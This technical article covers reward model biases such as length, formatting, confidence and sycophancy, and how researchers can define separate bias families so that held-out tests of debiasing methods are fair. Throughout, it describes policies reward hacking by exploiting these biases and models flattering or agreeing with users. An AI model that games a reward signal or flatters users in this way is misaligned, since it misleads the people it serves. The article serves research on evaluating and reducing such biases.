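# Defining distinct bias families for held-out reward model evaluation

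## Reward model biases and the reason for withholding a family

A reward model is a language model with a small added output layer. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which is higher when people would be more likely to prefer the response. Developers use reward models in place of human judges because training a language model takes far more judgments than people can supply. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to human choices, then train a second language model, the policy, to write responses that earn a high score.

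The data for the first stage are pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks one as preferred and the other as rejected. To turn these choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use in a form equivalent to this one:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

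Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r₁ and r₂ are their scores. The chance that people prefer the first response depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change this chance, so a score of 7 has meaning only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

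Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the loss for one pair as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ converts a score difference into the Bradley-Terry probability. The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points, which barely changes the parameters, and about 2.13 when it trails by two, which changes them much more. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so any property of the text that helps predict the annotator's choice will lower the loss.

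### From a preference to a bias

A feature is a measurable property of a response, such as its word count or its number of headings. A reward model has a bias when it systematically prefers a feature beyond what that feature adds to quality. (Researchers call a feature spurious when, roughly, it predicts preference without contributing to quality.)

Wang and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a small artificial case. They took questions in which the user suggests the correct answer and added "Yes, you are right" to the start of the preferred response with 80% probability and the rejected one with 20% probability. A reward model could get four pairs in five right using that phrase alone. More data of the same kind would not help, since the new pairs would carry the same correlation.

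Real preference data contain weaker versions of this. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. They then rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five features at a time (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness). On these rewrites, the features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with a strong reward model's choices (0.36).

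Policy training then turns the reward model's bias into policy behavior. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which slows this process but does not correct the scores. If the reward model favors longer responses regardless of content, the policy can easily raise its score by writing more, which researchers call reward hacking.

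*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) lists length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy among the attributes that reward models may favor. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tests five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the field, and its test setups include examples of most of these attributes.

The length test used correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and versions of them that a language model had expanded to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should pick either version over a wrong answer equally often. The oldest of the five reward models favored the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalized the long versions, so a length bias can run in either direction.

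Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate formatting bias by comparing a sentence that names three benefits of exercise with a numbered list of the same benefits. A reward model with this bias scores the list higher even where prose would suit the question better.

Reward models show confidence bias when a response opens with the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged.

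Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. To test for this, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Why developers want protection against unnamed biases

A developer who knows about a bias can measure it and train against it. Many available tools require this knowledge. For example, methods that edit a finished reward model usually need someone to specify the bias in advance, as Liu and colleagues point out. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) had few methods to compare with on sycophancy, because the others mostly targeted length or had no public code.

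Reward models also pick up preferences that nobody would think to list. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Engineers traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same task without them. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used an automated search to find that, on some topics, a leading open reward model preferred responses with three spaces between words.

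A bias can reach deployment even when developers already know about it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it within days. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that staff had discussed the risk beforehand but no deployment evaluation tracked it, and conceded that the company "can't predict every issue."

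Fixing biases one at a time can also shift the pressure of training from one biasing feature to another, because these features are correlated, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution*. This weakness has led to interest in methods that promise broader protection. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim to make a reward model robust when its developers do not know which features it might exploit.

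A promise that a method works on unknown biases is hard to test, because measuring a bias requires naming it, and then it is no longer unknown. Researchers therefore take a bias they already know, keep it out of the method's training, and measure it afterwards. Since biases come in clusters, they normally withhold a whole bias family, which is a set of biases they treat as one when deciding what to train against. A family is trained if the method saw it, either by name or through its training data, and withheld if the method did not see it and it serves only as a test.

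A withheld family is a fair substitute for a truly unknown bias only if it is about as different from the trained families as the unknown bias would be. For example, a bias involving goblins has very little to do with word count, so success on a withheld family closely related to word count is poor evidence about the goblin bias.

### Generalization or the same test again

Suppose developers train a method to counter a bias toward long answers, then test it on a withheld family they call "excessive detail". If the method does well, it may have learned something general about telling padding from substance, or the test may have just measured length again.

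A hypothetical example shows how easily the second can happen. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per word and another 0.3 points when a response is full of details, whether or not they are needed. A test pair compares a plain 100-word answer with a 180-word version full of unnecessary details. The longer version leads by 1.1 points, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a 75% chance of winning. Removing only the per-word reward reduces the lead to 0.3 points and the chance to 57%. Measured from an even chance, the bias toward excessive detail appears to have fallen by more than two thirds, even though the 0.3-point reward for details is unchanged.

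Something similar may have happened in a real test by Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026). *The Judge Can Debias Itself* studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. An existing bias detector, itself a fine-tuned language model, reviewed each verdict and sent back a critique. The detector had been trained on four biases: answer order, verbosity, cues about majority opinion, and positive framing. Yin and colleagues tested it on three other biases. On formatting, all three judges became less accurate. On confident wording, two became less accurate and one stayed level. On authority, where the wrong answer cites invented studies and institutions, all three improved, one of them from 51.0% to 61.8%.

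The detector's success on authority may reflect generalization, or it may reflect overlap with the biases in its training data. Invented citations probably make the wrong answer longer, and the detector had trained on verbosity. An appeal to what scholars think also resembles an appeal to what most people think, which was in the training data too. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right. The outcome also depends on the choice of withheld family, since the researchers would have reported a success if they had withheld only authority and a failure if they had withheld only formatting.

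### Three entangled pairs

Two features are entangled when they usually change together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Three entangled pairs cause most of the difficulty in choosing which family to withhold.

Adding detail to an answer almost always makes it longer, though an answer can easily be long without being detailed. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn to favor length because longer answers tend to be more comprehensive.

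Formatting, such as headings and bullets, correlates with organization because people who have organized their ideas often add headings too. But organization is how the ideas are grouped and ordered, so a text can have either one without the other.

Confidence tends to occur with sycophancy. For example, "You're absolutely right" is both emphatic and agreeable. A response can show one without the other by firmly contradicting the user, or by giving way with a timid "you may have a point".

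In the first two pairs, the second member is often real quality, since readers want relevant detail and good order. The annotators' 65.5% preference for structured answers probably arises partly because such answers are easier to follow. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models' preferences differed from people's least often on structure, in about 15% of cases, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. This complicates the scoring of a withheld test, because if every drop in the preference for detail counts as an improvement, a method that teaches the reward model to undervalue informative answers will score well. The newer models that penalize long correct answers suggest that such overcorrection does happen. Neither member of the third pair is good in itself, since firm wording suits a correct answer and agreement suits a user who is right.

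### Dividing too finely or too coarsely

Whether a withheld family is new depends on how finely one divides biases, from single phrases up to broad categories. The division can be too fine or too coarse.

If biases are divided too finely, some of the withheld ones will be relabeled variants of trained ones, and a method will reduce them merely by having reduced the trained ones. "Excessive detail" may be a relabeled variant of length. The goblin case is a cruder example. OpenAI searched its training data and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. If a method trained against "goblin" also works on "gremlin", that is very little evidence that it generalizes. The boundary of the family is less obvious. The family might be creature metaphors, or the whole playful manner that the reward signal was meant to encourage,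 and we can't tell which from a list of words.

Researchers also tend to give newly found biases narrow names. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that their reward model favored brief quotations from a named official in answers about events that had never happened. When they tested a wider description, invented details of any kind, the reward model favored those too, by 2.5 points on average. They warn that a bias found in this way may be a special case of a more general one. Anyone who trained against the quotations and withheld the invented details would be testing on a category that includes the trained bias.

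Dividing biases too coarsely creates a different problem. If "style" includes length, formatting and confidence, then training against any one of them means the whole family can no longer be withheld, and few others remain. A broad family can also combine distinct behaviors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user are separate behaviors. A method could reduce the praise but not the false agreement, and a single "sycophancy" score would hide the difference. Similarly, if authority, confidence and formatting were pooled under a heading such as "presentation", the detector's nine results from Yin and colleagues would average a gain of 1.2 percentage points, even though the detector made every judge worse on formatting.

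## Formal definitions of a distinct bias

Lamparth and colleagues give a full set of definitions, which they needed to tell whether a correction removes a bias or merely displaces it. The definitions make it possible to calculate how much of a held-out improvement is illusory. They do very little to limit how finely biases can be divided, so they give little help in deciding whether "excessive detail" is a separate bias or just another name for length.

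### Spurious and structurally relevant features

A feature map is a function φ(x, y) that assigns a number to each pair of a prompt x and a response y. The number could be the response's word count, or 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers choose a finite list of such functions, φ₁ to φ_K, and write Φ for the whole list.

The other definitions depend on an audit distribution, written μ, which is the population of prompts and responses on which someone takes the measurements. They also separate the true reward R, meaning how good a response really is, from the reward model's score R̃. A feature φᵢ is spurious if

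$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}]$$

A feature φᵢ is spurious if learning it doesn't improve an estimate of quality for someone who already knows the prompt and all the other listed features. Any feature that does improve the estimate is structurally relevant. For example, if quality depends only on detail, two equally detailed answers to the same prompt have the same expected quality whatever their lengths, so length is spurious and detail is relevant. The definition doesn't include the reward model's score, because whether a feature is spurious depends on what makes a response good.

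### What non-degeneracy excludes

Lamparth and colleagues assume that the listed features capture distinct attributes. Their formal version of this, called non-degeneracy, is that the Gram matrix

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Phi \Phi^{\top}]$$

is positive definite. Each entry of G is the average product of two features. Positive definite means that no weighted sum of the features is zero on every response, unless all the weights are zero. The assumption therefore excludes a feature that one could compute exactly by adding up multiples of the others.

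This is a very weak requirement. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det G = 1 - \rho^2$$

and it is positive definite unless ρ is exactly 1 or −1. If length and detail correlate at 0.95, either one accounts for 90% of the variance in the other, yet the determinant is 0.0975 and they count as two distinct features. Even some obvious copies pass. The logarithm of the word count is not a multiple of the word count, so both could be on the list, though nobody would call a preference for the logarithm a new bias.

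The assumption does guarantee that, given enough data, a regression can assign each feature its own coefficient. But when two features have a correlation of 0.95, the regression needs about ten times as many responses to estimate a coefficient as precisely as it would with uncorrelated features. For nearly collinear features, Lamparth and colleagues suggest reading the coefficients as ridge estimates, which shrink unstable values toward zero.

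### Linear reliance

The coefficients themselves are the linear reliance of the reward model on the listed features:

$$g = G^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Phi \tilde{R}]$$

This is the standard formula for the best linear prediction of the score from all the features at once. The entry gᵢ is the change in the predicted score when φᵢ rises by one unit and the other listed features stay the same.

The simplest correction for a single bias subtracts gᵢφᵢ from the score. Lamparth and colleagues show that this sets the reliance on φᵢ to zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged, provided they are measured on the same audit distribution. Subtracting a length bias in this way therefore never reduces the reliance on detail, and a test that appears to show a reduction must have measured something else.

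### An apparent reduction with no change in the bias

What such tests often measure is the slope on one feature alone. Suppose a reward model's score is

$$\tilde{R} = aL + bD$$

where L is length and D is detail, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Someone who withheld detail as a test family might regress the score on D without including L. The slope is the covariance of the score with D, divided by the variance of D, which is 1:

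$$\mathrm{Cov}(aL + bD,\, D) = a\,\mathrm{Cov}(L, D) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(D) = b + a\rho$$

Now suppose a method removes the length term completely and does nothing else. The score becomes bD and the slope becomes b. The measured bias has fallen by aρ, a fraction aρ/(b + aρ) of its original size, though the model's own weight on detail was b throughout. With a = b = 0.5, the results are:

| Correlation of length and detail | Slope on detail before | Slope on detail after | Apparent reduction |
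|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.50 | 49% |

Lamparth and colleagues analyze a linear case with the same algebra. In it, the covariance between an untouched feature and the score falls from ρa + b to b.

If b = 0, the reward model has no detail bias, but the test still measures one, and the method appears to eliminate it. If b = −0.2, with a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the slope goes from 0.2 to −0.2. The model penalized detail from the start, but the change looks like overcorrection.

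Measuring detail with length fixed removes the illusion. For two features, the linear reliance formula gives the coefficient on detail as

$$g_D = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{R}, D) - \rho\,\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde{R}, L)}{1 - \rho^2}$$

In the example with ρ = 0.8, both covariances are 0.9 before the correction, so the coefficient is (0.9 − 0.72)/0.36 = 0.5. After the correction, the covariance is 0.5 with detail and 0.4 with length, so the coefficient is (0.5 − 0.32)/0.36 = 0.5. The measured reduction is therefore correctly zero.

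The same calculation also detects real progress. If a method removed the length term and also halved the weight on detail, the slope on detail alone would fall from 0.9 to 0.25, or 72%. With length held fixed, the slope would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, the correct 50%.

This is exact only when the score is linear in the listed features and the list includes the trained feature. If the score also increases with confidence, and confidence correlates with detail even among answers of equal length, then removing a confidence bias would produce the same illusion unless the list included confidence.

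### Why preference data cannot settle the division

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which other features are listed. This is one obstacle to using even a large set of human choices to identify spurious features, and so the biases to divide into families. Suppose again that quality depends only on detail, which correlates with length at 0.8. If length is the only listed feature, it predicts quality and counts as structurally relevant. If detail is added to the list, length becomes spurious, though neither the responses nor anyone's preferences have changed.

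A list of features can also include redundant ones. If it contained word count twice, each copy would add nothing once the other was known, and both would count as spurious even if length really mattered. To avoid this, Lamparth and colleagues assume that for almost every response and every feature, another response exists that differs in that feature and matches on all the others. They concede that this assumption is fragile for natural language. A very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks, bullets or headings, so a formatting family measured by counts can never vary entirely independently of length. Yes-or-no features, or a rating of how confident a response sounds, aren't mechanically tied to length in this way.

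The measured reliance on a feature also depends on which responses are sampled. Lamparth and colleagues give an example of a score that includes one point per unit of a feature and another per unit squared. The reliance is 1.0 when the audited responses average zero on the feature, but −1.4 when they average 1.5 units lower. If the feature is length, the same reward model would look biased toward long answers on one benchmark and against them on another.

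Human choices also vary between datasets. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison of two human preference datasets, in which the rule "prefer neutrality over information" matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM and 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. An auditor would reach opposite conclusions about whether people value informativeness, depending on the dataset.

Pooling responses to different prompts adds a further distortion. Hard questions may draw both longer answers and different scores, and a policy cannot exploit the resulting correlation because it doesn't choose its prompts. Lamparth and colleagues therefore also define a centered version of linear reliance, which first subtracts each prompt's average from the features and the score. This version is better for testing distinctness because only score differences within a prompt matter.

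Lamparth and colleagues call a feature causally spurious if it has no direct effect on the true reward, so that any influence it has passes through other listed features. The data are not enough to determine whether a feature meets this definition. Their working definition agrees with the causal one only under extra conditions, such as enough independent variation among the features and no hidden common causes. They treat length as the standard mixed case because it has a direct effect, through comprehensiveness, and also carries the effects of hedging and sycophancy. Their definition would usually class length as structurally relevant, although most researchers who correct reward models treat it as a bias.

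*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which preference data support causal conclusions. Two of these conditions often fail in practice.

- **No confounding.** Nothing unobserved may influence both which responses people see and which they prefer. Medical experts who write their own prompts break this condition, because they ask questions that draw jargon-filled answers and also like such answers more than other users do.
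- **Positivity.** Every combination of the underlying features must have some chance of appearing. If complete answers are never concise, no quantity of data will separate people's taste for completeness from their taste for concision. If complete and concise answers are merely rare, separating the two takes far more data.

One experiment tested the effect of scarce combinations on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. It generated preferences from a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs with the same correlation, and from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs with a negative correlation. An ordinary test set would barely have revealed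 that the reward model was confusing the two features. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so this degree of entanglement is realistic.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that, on robot tasks, standard methods gained little from more comparisons of the same kind, while a method that also learned from stated reasons for the preferences kept improving. A reason such as "I chose this one for its examples" provides information about the division that the choice alone does not.

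### Definitions based on changing one attribute

Causal definitions avoid the problem of correlated features by comparing a response with an altered version of itself. Wang and colleagues use a definition called counterfactual invariance. A reward model r is invariant to a factor Z, such as length, if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if Z had taken the value z. A bias toward Z is any departure from this equality.

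Altered versions of a response are hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to say what a 100-word response would have been at 50 words. Their training method therefore enforces only that the reward model's outputs be statistically independent of Z, which they acknowledge is necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

The gap matters for withheld tests. In the example with ρ = 0.8, a score of −0.4L + 0.5D is uncorrelated with length, and fully independent of it if the features are normally distributed. But the score falls by 0.4 points for each added unit of length when detail is held fixed. The slope on detail alone drops from 0.9 to 0.18. A method that enforced only independence could therefore seem to cut a withheld detail bias by 80%, even though the weight on detail stayed at 0.5 and the model acquired a penalty on length.

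Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define a reward model's response to an attribute as an average treatment effect:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

Here R is the reward model's score, X is a prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are two responses that differ only in whether they have the attribute. The naive method instead subtracts the average score of responses that lack the attribute from the average score of those that have it.

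One test used a classifier that rates how positive a film review is and should ignore length. When reviews were selected so that length correlated more strongly with positive sentiment, the naive method found a larger length effect, while the causal estimate, based on rewritten reviews, stayed near zero. The naive method also found much larger length effects than the causal estimate on several leading reward models. NCSOFT had designed one of these models to correct biases in another, including length. The causal estimates suggested that the newer model had improved less on length than the naive method implied, and that it may have begun to penalize complexity.

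A causal definition still leaves open what should happen to other features, such as the length that usually comes with added detail. Srivastava and colleagues define their ideal altered response as one in which a single attribute changes, along with any features it affects. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) distinguishes this kind of total effect from a controlled direct effect, which is defined with an intermediate variable held fixed. *CoLD* (2025), a study of length bias in reward models for mathematical reasoning, similarly isolates the effect of length by holding content fixed, and notes that observed data do not directly provide this effect.

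Whether a bias is defined by its total or direct effect changes the result of a held-out test. Suppose that one unit of detail raises the score by 0.5 directly and also adds 0.8 units of length, each of which raises the score by another 0.5. The total effect of detail is then 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and a correction that removes the reward for length lowers it to 0.5. Even a flawless experiment would show this 44% reduction if it let length change with detail. The direct effect, measured with length fixed, is 0.5 before and after the correction. The total effect is useful for understanding training, since a policy that adds detail also collects the reward for the extra length, but only the direct effect can provide evidence that a method generalized beyond length.

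What counts as one attribute also depends on the direction and wording of the change. Adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it, and Reber and colleagues define a separate average for each direction. "Make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" specify different attributes, and the second is much closer to detail. The causal definition measures whatever attribute someone specifies, at any granularity.

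### Guarantees for learned representations

To avoid listing features by hand, some researchers train a model to split its internal representation of a response into a part that reflects quality and a part that doesn't, then compute the reward from the first part alone. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) defines the non-causal part as factors that do not affect the true reward, and gives response length and stylistic bias as examples. This assumes that length is spurious, whereas under the definitions of Lamparth and colleagues it usually would not be.

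*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the split between spurious and "bias-free" variables can be recovered from data under stated conditions. The proof assumes that hidden variables generate each text and that the text determines those variables. It also assumes a surrogate, which is an observed label for a spurious attribute such as length. The spurious group contains the variables that are statistically dependent on the surrogate, and the "bias-free" group is the largest set of variables independent of it.

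The first theorem requires the surrogate to take at least two values and the distribution of the spurious variables to change sufficiently with it. Under these conditions, a learned representation can capture all the information in the bias-free group and nothing from the spurious group. This guarantee applies to the bias-free group as a whole, not to the individual variables in it.

This helps less with distinctness than it may appear to. If the surrogate is length and detail correlates with length, then detail depends on the surrogate and also belongs to the spurious group, so the reward model would lose information that readers want. The theorem also cannot show whether length and detail are one bias or two, because it does not divide the spurious group any further. Ng and colleagues deliberately avoid identifying the variables inside the group, which would take stronger assumptions.

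Small-scale experiments support the theorem. On artificial data, the recovered variables and the true ones predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. Ng and colleagues also adapted Wang and colleagues' test with the planted phrase "Yes, you are right", varying how often the phrase accompanied correct answers in the test data. In the worst case, Ng and colleagues' method was 63% accurate, compared with 54% for Wang and colleagues' method, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scoring.

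A second theorem does not need the surrogate, which brings it closer to the problem of unknown biases. It relies on differences between human labelers, assuming that each labeler's reward is a linear function of some subset of the hidden variables, and recovers the variables that all labelers share. If one labeler responds to variables 1 to 4 and another to variables 3 to 5, the shared ones are 3 and 4. The shared variables are exactly the bias-free ones only if every labeler responds to every real component of quality and no spurious variable influences all labelers. Ng and colleagues state that a spurious factor common to all labelers would be indistinguishable from a true one. For example, a universal preference for longer answers would be counted as part of quality. Their experiments all supplied the surrogate, so they did not test this second theorem.

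## How published bias lists draw the lines

The formal definitions start from a list of features but don't specify who writes it. In practice, a researcher who needs a family to withhold can pick one from a published list of biases. These lists divide biases differently, largely because they were written for different purposes.

### Three lists and their principles

The broadest list belongs to JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built to test both reward models and generative judges, which are language models that write out a verdict. It sorts 12 types of bias into four categories according to where the irrelevant cue enters:

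- Superficial quality covers the wording of the response itself. Its seven types are length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness.
- Context covers text around the responses, such as a note that 90% of people prefer one of them (bandwagon bias) or a "wait, wait, wait" inserted between the two (superficial reflection).
- Presentation covers the order in which the responses appear.
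- Diversity covers cues about the writer's gender or race.

The context and presentation types apply only to a judge that sees both responses at once. A reward model scores each response separately, so only nine types apply to it, and seven of those are in one category.

Zhou and colleagues also separate biases from errors. In their view, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 may simply lack the ability to spot the mistake. They criticize two earlier lists for mixing the two, CALM for including "fallacy oversight" and EvalBiasBench for including "familiar knowledge". CALM tested only generative judges, and checked whether their verdicts stayed the same but not whether they were correct. EvalBiasBench had only 80 handwritten examples, covering six types of bias.

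Liu and colleagues wrote their list for BiasReducer, which learns a separate correction for each entry. The list includes length, formatting, confidence, sycophancy, verbosity, hedging, and the use of emoji and exclamation marks. An attribute qualifies if a program can measure it in text. For every attribute except hedging, Liu and colleagues also made rewrites designed to change it.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists the narrowest biases. Its method, CIRM, suppresses neurons whose activity tracks one of five simple quantities: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, or bold markers in a response, or the share of its words that also occur in the prompt.

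The table matches the entries by what they describe. A dash means that a list has no close equivalent.

| Feature | JudgeBiasBench | BiasReducer | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Length | Length, verbosity | Characters |
| Formatting | Beauty | Formatting, emoji and exclamation marks | Bold markers, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks |
| Confidence | Assertiveness | Confidence, hedging | – |
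| Agreement with the user | Sycophancy | Sycophancy | – |
| Detail | Concreteness | Verbosity (in part) | – |
| Citations | Authority | – | – |
| Emotional tone | Sentiment | Emoji and exclamation marks (in part) | Exclamation marks (in part) |
| Repeating the prompt | – | – | Word overlap |
| Identity of the writer | Gender, race | – | – |

Entries in the same row are often not equivalent. JudgeBiasBench defines concreteness as a preference for specific details, including numbers and complex terminology. This combines detail with jargon, which Bharadwaj and colleagues test separately. The nearest entry in BiasReducer is verbosity, which covers only unnecessary detail and repetition.

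The lists also split the same feature differently. BiasReducer has separate entries for confidence and hedging, whereas JudgeBiasBench has one entry, assertiveness, for preferring firm wording to hedged wording. A researcher who trained against confidence and held out hedging would be testing the other end of the same scale.

CIRM's list carries the greatest risk of relabeled variants, as one of the baselines in the CIRM experiments illustrates. This baseline is a plain length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character and takes no account of anything else. The experimenters had reward models pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then counted how often the chosen response had more of a feature than the rejected one. For one reward model, the penalty changed the results as follows:

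| Feature | Chosen response has more, before | After the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 54.9% | 25.7% |
| Paragraph breaks | 55.9% | 39.1% |
| Bold markers | 65.3% | 55.4% |
| Exclamation marks | 67.6% | 59.0% |
| Word overlap with the prompt | 55.5% | 52.0% |

The length penalty removed nearly two thirds of the preference for bold text, measured as the excess over 50%, even though it cannot detect bold text. A researcher who had held out bold markers would have recorded a large improvement from correcting for length alone.

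### How JudgeBiasBench builds its tests

For each type of bias, Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 response pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of human choices. For the seven superficial quality types, a language model rewrote both responses. It weakened or removed the feature in the preferred response and added it to the rejected one, with instructions to change as little else as possible. For gender and race, Zhou and colleagues put a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the preferred response and left the other alone.

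They took two precautions. First, for every type except length, they sampled only pairs in which the rejected response was at most twice as long as the preferred one. A 300-word rejected response could still be paired with a 150-word preferred one. They applied this cap before the rewriting, so it does not limit how many words a new citation or heading adds.

The second precaution was consistency filtering. A stronger language model judged each rewritten pair again, and Zhou and colleagues discarded the pair if its choice no longer matched the original human preference. Between 291 and 397 of the 500 pairs remained for each superficial quality type. One discarded rewrite was for the prompt "I want to argue with you". The rewriting model was supposed to make the rejected reply more attractive, but it improved the content along with the formatting, producing a well-organized guide to debating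 that was more useful than the preferred reply.

Two human annotators then checked 100 of the surviving pairs. They found the intended feature in 95% of them and an unchanged order of quality in 97%. The order was preserved least often for beauty, in 14 of 16 pairs. The annotators were not instructed to check whether any other listed feature had also changed, so the checks are good evidence that the rejected response was still worse, but not that the two versions differed in only one bias.

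The benchmark's main measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate, or flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{judgments correct before rewriting and wrong after}}{\text{judgments correct before rewriting}}$$

Suppose a reward model judges 80 of 100 original pairs correctly, then gets 20 of those 80 wrong after the rewriting. Its flip rate is 25%. The 20 pairs it misjudged from the start do not count, because it may have been unable to tell which response was better.

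The seven reward models had overall flip rates between 11.4% and 26.6%. Among the superficial quality types, beauty had the highest average flip rate, at 36%, followed by length (25%), concreteness (19%), assertiveness (18%), sycophancy (16%), sentiment (10%) and authority (8%). Accuracy on the original pairs was a poor predictor of a model's overall flip rate. Two models were both about 83% accurate, but one had a flip rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%.

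Some flips have little to do with bias. For one of the most robust reward models, 288 judgments went from correct to wrong, but 243 went from wrong to correct. Because its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, much of its flip rate probably reflects general instability when the wording changes. For the least robust model, 639 judgments went from correct to wrong and 182 went the other way, and accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. A held-out test that uses flip rates should therefore report flips in both directions.

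### The relatives that stay in training

Withholding one superficial quality type leaves six others from the same category available for training, and some of them are similar to it. Zhou and colleagues illustrate most of their types with the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The beauty version adds bold type, a heading ("Analysis Summary"), extra words and a statement that the answer follows careful calculation. The length version adds a very similar statement about detailed examination. The sycophancy version, "You are absolutely correct", is also assertive. These examples illustrate the definitions and are not test items, but a method trained on length and assertiveness would already have been trained on most of the features in the beauty example.

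Withholding the whole category would avoid this problem, but it would leave only gender and race for training a reward model. The list has no intermediate grouping between a single type and a group of seven.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that correcting for one type of bias can affect others. In one test of BiasReducer on the seven superficial quality types, they applied only the sycophancy correction to all of them. This raised one reward model's accuracy over all seven types by 6.6 percentage points. Sycophancy pairs make up just 12% of the total, so accuracy on them would have had to rise by about 54 points to account for the whole gain. Much of it almost certainly came from pairs labeled with other biases. The overlap varies between models, since the same correction slightly reduced accuracy on two of the five.

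The full version of BiasReducer raised average accuracy on these seven types from 67.0% to 73.9%. Authority, sentiment and concreteness have no exact counterpart among its attributes, but they may not count as withheld biases because BiasReducer could still apply its length, verbosity and formatting corrections to those pairs. The published average also doesn't show how much each type improved.

The CIRM experiments include a weaker claim of the same kind. An appendix compares answers to "Who is Larry Page?" from a language model trained with and without CIRM's corrections, and reports fewer unnecessary lists with them. Lists were not among the five features, so the appendix suggests that CIRM can generalize to unknown biases. This is one example, and most of its list items start with a bold label, which CIRM did treat. The paper's limitations section leaves unclear how well the method works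 beyond the five features.

Zhou and colleagues generated training examples for every bias type the benchmark tests. One reward model trained on these examples had a flip rate of 9.3%, compared with 31.2% after ordinary training. This shows that the training worked on the named biases, but it is not evidence about unnamed ones.

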